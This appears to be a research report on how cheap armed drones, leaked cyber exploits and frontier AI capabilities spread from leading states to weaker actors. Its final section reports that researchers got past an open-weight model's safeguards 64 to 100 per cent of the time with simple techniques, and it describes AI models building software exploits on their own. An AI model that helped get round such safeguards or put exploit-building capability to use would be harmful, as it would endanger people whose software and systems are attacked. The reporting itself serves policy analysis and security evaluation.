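Iraqi government forces were among the first to copy Islamic State's bombing method and were using it in Mosul by April 2017. Armed groups in other countries took longer to copy it.

| Actor | First known attacks with small armed drones | Years after Islamic State's first deadly attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government forces | By April 2017 | Less than 1 |
| Mexican cartels | By 2020 | 4 at most |
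| Myanmar's resistance | 2021 | 5 |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | Spring 2023 | About 7 |
| Al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | September 2023 | 7 |
| Azawad Liberation Front, Mali | July 2024 | 8 |

These delays count against the simplest form of the commercial view. Quadcopters were on sale around the world in 2016, and videos of Islamic State's attacks were easy to find. Some of the groups had less reason to want drones in 2016, and Myanmar's new resistance forces formed only after the February 2021 coup. But Al-Qaeda's affiliate was already fighting several governments and still took seven years to adopt drones.

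**Mexico.** Police in the state of Guanajuato arrested four men with a bomb-carrying drone in October 2017. Cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). In 2025 journalists reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPVs. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the attacks had multiplied before those reports. The largest proportional increase came in 2021, before Ukraine formed the legion in February 2022. The cartels must have learned the basics elsewhere, though training in Ukraine may have improved their later attacks.

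**The Sahel.** Al-Qaeda's Sahel affiliate, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), began badly with drones in September 2023, when its quadcopter dropped two improvised bombs on a rival militia in Mali and neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 187 JNIM drone attacks by mid-November 2026 from ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation. Attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, and its predecessors bring the total for West Africa to 235.

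ADF Magazine reports a much lower count, with nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across all of Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024. Either most of JNIM's 187 attacks took place in 2026 or the two counts use different definitions. Both counts show attacks rising quickly.

The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023, and that the group first used one-way attack drones about ten months later, against Malian and Russian troops. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a CNN report that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the group and helping to run its operations. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects the accusation that it supports illegal armed groups. JNIM, which has no confirmed foreign trainers, attacked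 with drones before the FLA did. The two groups are now allied, and JNIM may have learned from the FLA, but Reuters could not establish whether it had.

UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State's central organisation had also sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches. By ACLED's count, the West African branch had used attack drones only 15 times since 2024, so instruction does not guarantee rapid progress.

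**Sudan.** The Rapid Support Forces, a militia at war with Sudan's army, used short-range drones in the first month of the war, in spring 2023. The army later used converted civilian drones and received Ukrainian help, according to *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026). In May 2025 the militia attacked Port Sudan, the army's temporary capital, from hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers at Yale had identified six large Chinese-made drones at the militia's airfield in Nyala, but Nyala is more than 1,000 kilometres from Port Sudan, and analysts dispute which type of drone was used.

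Zaidan blames the United Arab Emirates for supplying the militia's advanced drones, which the Emirates denies. The army bought Turkish drones, and the militia acquired Chinese air defences to shoot them down. In February 2026 a Turkish-made drone destroyed one of those defence systems. Shop-bought drones were enough to start Sudan's drone war, but the long-range phase depended on states. A senior UN official said that drone strikes killed more than 1,100 civilians between January and June 2026, about 80 per cent of all recorded civilian deaths in that period.

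Resistance groups in Myanmar began bombing the army with commercial and homemade drones in 2021. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups used large numbers of them in an offensive in the north-east that overran many army posts. Few of these fighters had a patron willing to give them aircraft, so Myanmar is among the best evidence for the view that drones spread through commercial markets. The army later responded with Chinese-made drones and jammers.

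### Iran's design in Russian and American factories

Great powers have copied cheap drones from weaker states. Iran's Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone with a small propeller engine and enough range to reach distant cities. It was apparently in use by July 2021, when a drone hit the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman. Russia, which had been building missiles since the 1940s, began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, a use lag of about one year.

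Russia also paid Iran for the means to make the drone, which it calls the Geran-2, at a factory in Alabuga, Tatarstan. The factory first assembled Iranian kits, then gradually made more of each aircraft on site. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated output at about 2,700 a month. At that rate, Russia would take about two and a half months to make as many drones as SIPRI's data show Iran delivering to it in four years. Iran became much less important as a supplier because it sold the design.

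The United States took longer to field such a drone. American engineers studied a captured Shahed, and the Arizona company SpektreWorks developed a similar aircraft, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which costs about $35,000. American forces first used it in combat in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, nearly five years after the *Mercer Street* attack. The United States could have built such a drone decades earlier, but it preferred expensive missiles that were more likely to get through. It was similarly slow to adopt laser-guided bombs.

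Lewis (2026), in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports that conflict monitors have since recorded the Shahed and its Russian versions in Mali. Russian forces there fight for the government against the same insurgents who use cheap FPVs.

### Whether cheap drones favour the weak

*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, Africa Center for Strategic Studies, October 2026) argues that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage, and that African governments will need several layers of defence. In Mali, for example, the insurgent groups JNIM and the FLA attacked across the country in April 2026, took several towns and killed the defence minister at his home. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drones as a major factor in the insurgents' resurgence. A drone costing a few hundred dollars can threaten any of the airfields, fuel depots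 and helicopters that a government has to protect.

Armed groups cannot match a state's output, however. Ukraine makes about 27,000 drones a day, while JNIM has carried out 187 drone attacks in just over three years. Lewis reports that air strikes in Mali rose from just under seven per week before the April offensive to nearly 16 per week afterwards. At the higher rate, the government and its Russian allies carry out as many strikes in twelve weeks as JNIM has in its whole campaign. The difference is very large, though the comparison is rough because the government's total includes crewed aircraft and JNIM's attacks cover several countries.

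Cheap drones have also given many governments air power they lacked. Goxho (2026) describes states with no previous access to uncrewed weapons adopting them in large numbers, at the same time as armed groups. Range also limits how governments can use them. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* notes that Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about 300 kilometres to a forward base in 2022 because the country is so large. Small FPV drones have a far shorter range, which restricts insurgents even more.

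More strikes do not necessarily bring a government closer to victory. Recorded deaths from air strikes in Mali rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60. The Conflict Insights Group, the American research organisation that analysed the strikes, expects civilian deaths to help the insurgents recruit. Russian and Malian forces have retaken only some of the territory they lost in April.

Cheap drones have helped weak actors most before their enemies adapted. Islamic State's advantage lasted about a year, from its first deadly drone attack in October 2016 to the collapse of its programme in September 2017. Myanmar's resistance kept its advantage for roughly three years, until the army had enough drones and jammers to help it retake towns in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army. Ukraine has lasted longer against a much larger enemy because its factories,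 engineers and foreign money let it replace its drone designs as fast as Russia learns to stop them.

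## Cyber tools: copying code and being able to use it

Ukraine has to replace every drone it loses, but a cyber tool is code, so an attacker can use it against thousands of computers and still have it, or send a copy to an ally in seconds. A few of the best American tools have reached other countries within weeks of a leak. The ability to damage a particular target at a chosen time has spread far more slowly, because that takes more than a copy of the code.

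### How an exploit gains and loses its value

Most advanced cyber tools contain an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to or control of a system. Skilled people may need months to find a suitable flaw and write a reliable exploit, although AI models now do some of this work. After that, copying the file takes almost no time or money. The owner may not notice a theft, and a navy can't intercept the file as it could a shipment of weapons.

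An exploit works only while the flaw it uses remains. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch that removes it from every computer whose owner installs the patch. The attacker can't predict when this will happen. In *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, Acton compares the problem to attacking a mobile missile launcher while it happens to be parked.

Patches take time to have their full effect. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, classifies exploits by how far the repair has progressed. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Others use flaws the maker knows about but has not fixed, or has fixed with a patch that some users have not installed. Smeets's *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) gives an average of just over a month for patching moderately severe flaws in web applications. Makers of industrial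 control systems take 150 days on average to produce a patch, and power stations and factories may then take much longer to install it.

Attackers also take a risk whenever they use an exploit. Blessing (2020), in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, points out that a victim who detects the attack can patch the flaw, and that other actors can modify the tool and use it against its first owner. Missile wreckage is less useful to whoever finds it, because they still need a factory to build another missile.

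### EternalBlue: five years of secrecy, then 28 days

EternalBlue is an exploit for Microsoft Windows. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, secretly used it for more than five years, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. Some NSA staff thought it so dangerous that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The agency did so only in early 2017, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

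By then it had lost control of some of its tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members remain unidentified, began releasing them in August 2016 and offered the rest to the highest bidder. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, dates the release of a large bundle of tools, including EternalBlue, to 14 April 2017.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous step |
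|---|---|---|
| By mid-2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue in secret | – |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch | Nearly 5 years or more |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 31 days |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads | 28 days |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads | 46 days |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets attributes WannaCry to North Korean state hackers and says it made very little money, partly because they built it badly.

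Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, created NotPetya. It started in Ukrainian accounting software and looked like ransomware, but it could not unlock the files it encrypted, so in practice it destroyed them. It spread around the world and even reached Russian companies.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars each. Rough estimates put WannaCry's cost at about $4 billion, according to the risk-modelling firm Cyence, and NotPetya's at more than $10 billion, according to a White House assessment.

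Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Many computer owners had not installed it, and NotPetya had other ways to spread once inside a company's network. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years* quotes experts who expected attackers to keep adapting EternalBlue long after the patch.

North Korea first used the exploit about five years after the NSA did, but only 28 days after the leak. It could evidently operate the exploit as soon as it had the file, so nearly all of the American lead had depended on secrecy. A small state that acquired the plans for a stealth fighter would still be decades from flying one. Smeets thinks neither attack would have done nearly as much damage without the leaked American tools.

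### How Chinese groups got there first

At least one foreign group, Buckeye, was using related NSA tools before the leak. In *Buckeye*, the security company Symantec dates the group's first known use of them to 31 March 2016, 379 days before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Other researchers link the group to China, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017.

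Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and seemed to be newer, so it probably did not come from the leak. Symantec thinks the group most likely recorded an American attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording. It considers theft from a poorly protected NSA server or a leak by a disloyal insider less likely. Buckeye also added an exploit for a Windows flaw that it had apparently discovered itself and that Microsoft did not patch until March 2019.

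A second Chinese group, APT31, seems to have had more direct access. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* presents strong evidence that APT31 had the actual files of another NSA-linked exploit.

Buckeye could probably learn from an American attack because it already had people who could rebuild the tool and improve it. Few small states have this adoption capacity, so most would probably have to wait until someone published a finished tool or sold them one. Once a tool is in circulation, arresting its users does not remove it. Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but someone was still using its version of the NSA tool in September 2018.

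### Why a copy of Stuxnet is not enough

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed how fast they spun while showing the operators normal readings. Some Iranian scientists lost their jobs because their superiors blamed them for the breakdowns. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

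The work took years, continuing from the Bush administration into Obama's. Acton describes a huge intelligence operation to learn how the plant worked and how Iran's enrichment programme was organised. According to Smeets, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped collect information on the centrifuges. The attackers rebuilt part of the plant with similar machines, some of them from Libya's abandoned nuclear programme, and repeatedly tested the code on them.

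Stuxnet also spread to computers in many other countries, where it did no physical damage because those computers did not control the right equipment. Security companies have had copies since 2010, so its ownership lag was very short. But a copy is of little use against a different plant, and it does not include the intelligence and testing behind the original attack. In the interview, about 15 years after Stuxnet was discovered, Smeets and his host still treat it as the leading public example of a sophisticated attack.

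Acton compares this with guided munitions, which also depend on good intelligence about the target. A cyber attacker has to know how the target's systems work and what else depends on them. In 2008 the United States attacked a terrorist website in Saudi Arabia without understanding this well enough and reportedly disrupted more than 300 other servers.

Smeets compares untargeted and targeted cyber attacks to two thefts. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street and take a handbag. Taking a handbag from one particular car while somebody is driving it at two in the afternoon requires far more planning. He thinks a person could learn to carry out an untargeted attack from a single hacking course.

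Planned attacks are hard even for a great power with long experience, as Sandworm's record shows. In December 2016 it blacked out part of Kyiv, using a publicly known flaw in the grid's protective equipment. By then it had been attacking Ukraine's grid for at least a year and learning how the grid worked. Another attempt failed in April 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion, but the security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that Sandworm had caused another power cut in October 2022.

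### What a cyber force needs besides exploits

Smeets divides the requirements of a military cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. A force needs technical staff to find flaws, write code, test it and run operations, as well as linguists, lawyers, strategists and specialists who choose targets. Some governments have believed six weeks of training is enough for an operator, while others have concluded it takes at least a year. Skills also fade without practice, so a unit that was good ten years ago may not be good now.

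Exploits may matter less than most people suppose. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the US government was keeping probably dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. WannaCry and NotPetya are apparent exceptions, but neither attack depended on knowing any one victim well. A powerful exploit is most useful to an attacker who does not much care whose computers it hits.

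Infrastructure includes the servers and accounts from which a force runs its operations. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on these to target people involved in the 2016 American election. A cyber range, a simulated network for training and for testing tools, costs far more. Smeets says many European ranges cost a few million dollars, while the US Army was investing about $1 billion in its own. A cheap range can reproduce only a small part of a real target.

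The last requirement, organisation, includes the legal authority to act. Some commands are allowed to operate only in wartime, which makes it hard to keep good staff or give them experience. The Dutch cyber command had never deployed independently when Smeets gave the interview, although the Dutch intelligence services have a strong reputation. Britain's National Cyber Force combines military and intelligence staff, so its operators have work in peacetime.

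This account works best for governments that want predictable results and worry about collateral damage. Iran needed much less in 2012, when a group linked to its government wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company (20,000 of them, according to Smeets). The attack was crude compared with Stuxnet, but it came only two years after Stuxnet's discovery.

### Many cyber forces, few known users

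Craig finds in *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* that states have founded cyber forces notably faster than earlier states adopted battleships, aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons.

| What the count covers | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| States with a military cyber force, out of 172 with armed forces (Blessing) | 7 in 2000 | 61 in 2018 |
| Military cyber units in 95 countries that had suffered known attacks (Craig) | 5 in 2000 | 63 in 2017 |

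Most of the growth in Blessing's count came after 2007, when only ten states had such a force. Even in 2018, nearly two-thirds of the states he covers had none, including every country in sub-Saharan Africa except Nigeria and South Africa. Craig's total is slightly higher although he covers fewer countries, probably because he defines a unit more broadly.

Craig also tested whether attacks prompt states to create these units. In a given year, 9.8 per cent of countries that had suffered a known attack in the previous three years created one, compared with 3.1 per cent of the others. Fear seems to speed up adoption here, as it does for conventional arms. However, 32 of the 51 new units appeared in countries with no recent known attack.

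Founding a unit is much easier than getting results from it. A government can rename an office or appoint a commander without having anyone who can break into a foreign network. Blessing cites Smeets's finding that most cyber organisations in NATO countries were still at an early stage in 2019. Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts* lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few states that actively conduct cyber operations.

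Public records of attacks give a larger number. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* identified 16 countries suspected of sponsoring nearly 200 operations since 2005. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy counted at least 40 states carrying out cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011, according to Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security*. These counts can include anything from espionage to sabotage, so a state may appear in them without having a capable military force.

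The record of known operations is also incomplete. Western security companies mostly see attacks on their own customers, and they may be reluctant to expose operations by friendly governments. Some inactive cyber forces may be able to attack but lack permission, much as France could have built a global strike network but chose not to. The United States planned a wide cyberattack on Iran's infrastructure, called Nitro Zeus, in case nuclear talks failed, but never carried it out.

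### Buying access from a spyware company

Patrons have shared cyber tools less readily than missiles. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets advises allies not to expect much help from their friends. Each additional user makes a target more likely to discover a tool, so a patron that shares one may lose the use of it.

Spyware companies sell governments remote access to the phones of chosen people, and they replace their exploits when Apple or Google patches the old ones, so the buyer needs few skilled people and no exploits of its own. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that had contracts for commercial spyware or digital forensics between 2011 and 2023. Digital forensics includes tools for searching phones that the police have already seized, so some of the 74 may not have had remote access.

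The best-known sellers are NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, and Intellexa, a group of companies that sells a rival product, Predator. Of the 74 governments, 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. This concentration gives Israel's export licensing office considerable influence over who has the technology, which fits the supplier view.

Few prices are public. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, or $115,000 per phone in total. An NSO executive later testified in an American court that European governments had typically paid $7 million to monitor up to 15 phones at a time. Even $7 million is not much more than the price of one TB2 drone, so most governments could afford it.

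Sanctions have hurt some sellers without closing the market. The United States restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021, which contributed to its financial difficulties, but the company survived and American investors bought it in 2025. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder in March 2024, but Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still active and obtaining new zero-days.

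Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments, not including Israel, backed a voluntary code of practice. Like the Missile Technology Control Regime, the code does not bind some of the main suppliers. Nobody has yet measured whether it has reduced sales.

### From government customers to criminals

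Spyware exploits have also spread beyond the governments and companies that were supposed to control them. The clearest case is Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for Apple's iPhone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes its use by at least three different parties in 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. Help Net Security's *Coruna* dates the kit's next appearance to July, when a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

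The kit therefore took about five months to get from the first known user to the second, and about ten to reach the criminals. These intervals are based on when Google saw the kit, and each group may have had it earlier. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

The security company iVerify, quoted in The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026), called the use of Coruna the first observed mass attack on iPhones. iVerify also saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from groups linked to the US government, but these do not establish who built it.

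The kit the criminals used, Coruna, worked only on iPhones with software from December 2023 or earlier, so by the end of 2025 it threatened only people who had gone about two years without a full update. The patches had probably made the kit less valuable to spies, which would explain how criminals could get it. But Google warns that several groups now have the kit's advanced techniques and can still use them with newly discovered flaws.

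Insiders are another source. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. The contractor had meant them only for the US government and selected allies. Williams could deliver them without smuggling goods by sea or using a front company.

### Which lag shrinks for software

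The ownership lag can shrink from decades to days, but only after a state loses control of its tool. Until then, secrecy can preserve a lead for years, as it did with EternalBlue. A leading state therefore cannot plan on losing its advantage gradually, as is typical with rifles or jets, because a cyber tool it has kept to itself for five years may become available worldwide in an afternoon.

The use lag shrinks almost as much for attackers who will accept any victim. North Korea turned a leaked exploit into a worldwide attack in four weeks, and the criminals behind the fake financial websites did not need to know anything about the sites' visitors.

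The effect lag depends on how alike the targets are. Millions of iPhones run the same software, so a company can find a way to break into them once and sell it to dozens of governments. A small state with a few million dollars can therefore get surveillance close to a great power's, at least until its supplier cuts it off. Power grids and enrichment plants differ from one another, so an attacker has to study each one separately. No small state is publicly known to have matched Stuxnet, even though its code has been available since 2010.

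## How fast frontier AI spreads, and where the comparison with weapons fails

A trained AI model, like an exploit, is a file that its holder can copy. The file contains the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with suitable computers can run it. But an army that downloads a model does not gain the ability to train the next one, and it needs much more equipment and staff before the model is useful in a war.

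### Training a model, running one and fighting with one

| What the actor has | What it requires | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to train a frontier model | Huge numbers of advanced chips, skilled researchers, data and a great deal of money | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a few Chinese companies some months behind |
| Access to run a strong model | An account with the developer, or a copy of open weights and computers to run it | Almost every government and most people with an internet connection |
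| The organisation to use it in war | Sensors, current data, secure networks, trained staff and weapons | The United States on a large scale, a few other states in part |

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. All three companies are American, and their main pursuers are the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek.

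If a small state is one that cannot develop the technology alone, nearly every country is a small state in frontier AI, including some very rich ones. The United Arab Emirates made an early attempt when its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates that Falcon took about one-ninetieth as much computation to train as GPT-4. Falcon scored 104 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

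Running a model is much easier. Most users pay the developer for access and never hold the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Running an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's permission, but the best ones are very large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of nearly 90 top-end consumer graphics cards. A ministry or a well-funded armed group can buy or rent that much hardware. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance after a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

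The United States, through Maven, is the clearest example of a country whose military uses frontier AI on a large scale. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) reports that by 2024 AI companies were already adapting general-purpose models with military data. It also notes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender are not general-purpose models, so an army can automate much of its targeting without frontier AI.

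### How far behind the followers are

The follower lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and a more widely available model reaching it. Most estimates use the best open-weight model as the follower, because anyone can download it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the world's best by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and it treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. This is a generous standard. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

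Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error overlap heavily, so the two models may count as level on the generous standard.

The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses a different index and measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so release-day figures understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

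Two groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on short tasks and on simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but like one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 scored about as well on a separate index, made by Epoch AI's researchers, as the best closed models had roughly half a year earlier.

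| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best Chinese open model | 93 days |
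| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best American open model | 177 days |

The shorter figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this. The leading companies also hold some models back, and all these estimates measure from a closed model's public release, so they leave out any time a company had the capability to itself, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

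The lag between open and closed models shows no clear steady trend. On a composite score from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, open models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo about 16 months after its March 2023 release, but matched GPT-4o in about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. In cyber skills, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the July figure represented a narrower gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then.

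### Why a short lag can be a large gap

Three or four months is far shorter than the 17 years France took to adopt a breech-loading rifle, but AI models improve much faster than rifles did. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

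If a follower moves along the same curve *L* months late, the tasks it can handle are shorter than the leader's by the factor

2<sup>−*L*/3.6</sup>

With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a follower 7.2 months behind the leader handles tasks a quarter as long, and one 12 months behind handles tasks about a tenth as long.

| Follower lag | Task length as a share of the leader's | If the leader manages 27 hours |
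|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 56 per cent | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 46 per cent | 12.5 hours |
| 7.2 months | 25 per cent | 6.75 hours |
| 12 months | 10 per cent | 2.7 hours |

The same curve soon takes the follower past any fixed level. A follower 7.2 months behind will manage 27-hour tasks in 7.2 months. By then the leader will be at 108 hours, and the gap between them will have grown from about 20 hours to 81. Whether the follower is "catching up" therefore depends on what the capability is for. In a contest between two armies or two hackers, the ratio matters, and it stays at four to one. If a task is dangerous at a certain level of skill no matter what anyone else can do, the lag only delays the danger.

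The faster AI progresses, the further behind a given lag leaves a follower. METR earlier estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, a follower 7.2 months behind could handle tasks about half as long as the leader's. Progress is now about twice as fast, so the same follower could handle tasks only about a quarter as long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a similar result from METR's study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

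ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. Within that range, the follower in the example would be at between 21 and 28 per cent of the leader's task length. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the shares in the table are more reliable than the hours.

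Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI reports from work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google does. He also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If he is right about slower growth on real work, each month of lag leaves the follower less far behind in capability than the formula implies.

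The formula also assumes that followers are equally late at everything, but the AISI results suggest that they are later on long tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a February model for the first third of one simulated attack, then stalled. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such a gap is compatible with a short lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on one general index, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

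### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

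The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers got most of the capability, but Anthropic could still refuse particular uses or withdraw the model.

By September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues judged to be strong at building exploits by itself too. They got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but Barry also places GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models in March or April, roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits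 before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

The next step took about as long. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed comparably on three new simulated networks. AISI notes that neither model completed its hardest network.

So defenders in the programme had about five months. That is enough time to find a great many flaws, but makers of industrial control systems take about that long to produce a patch.

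### How followers stay close

Chinese developers do a lot of original work, and Moonshot and DeepSeek publish much of it. They also get some help from the leading AI developers, whether or not those developers mean to give it.

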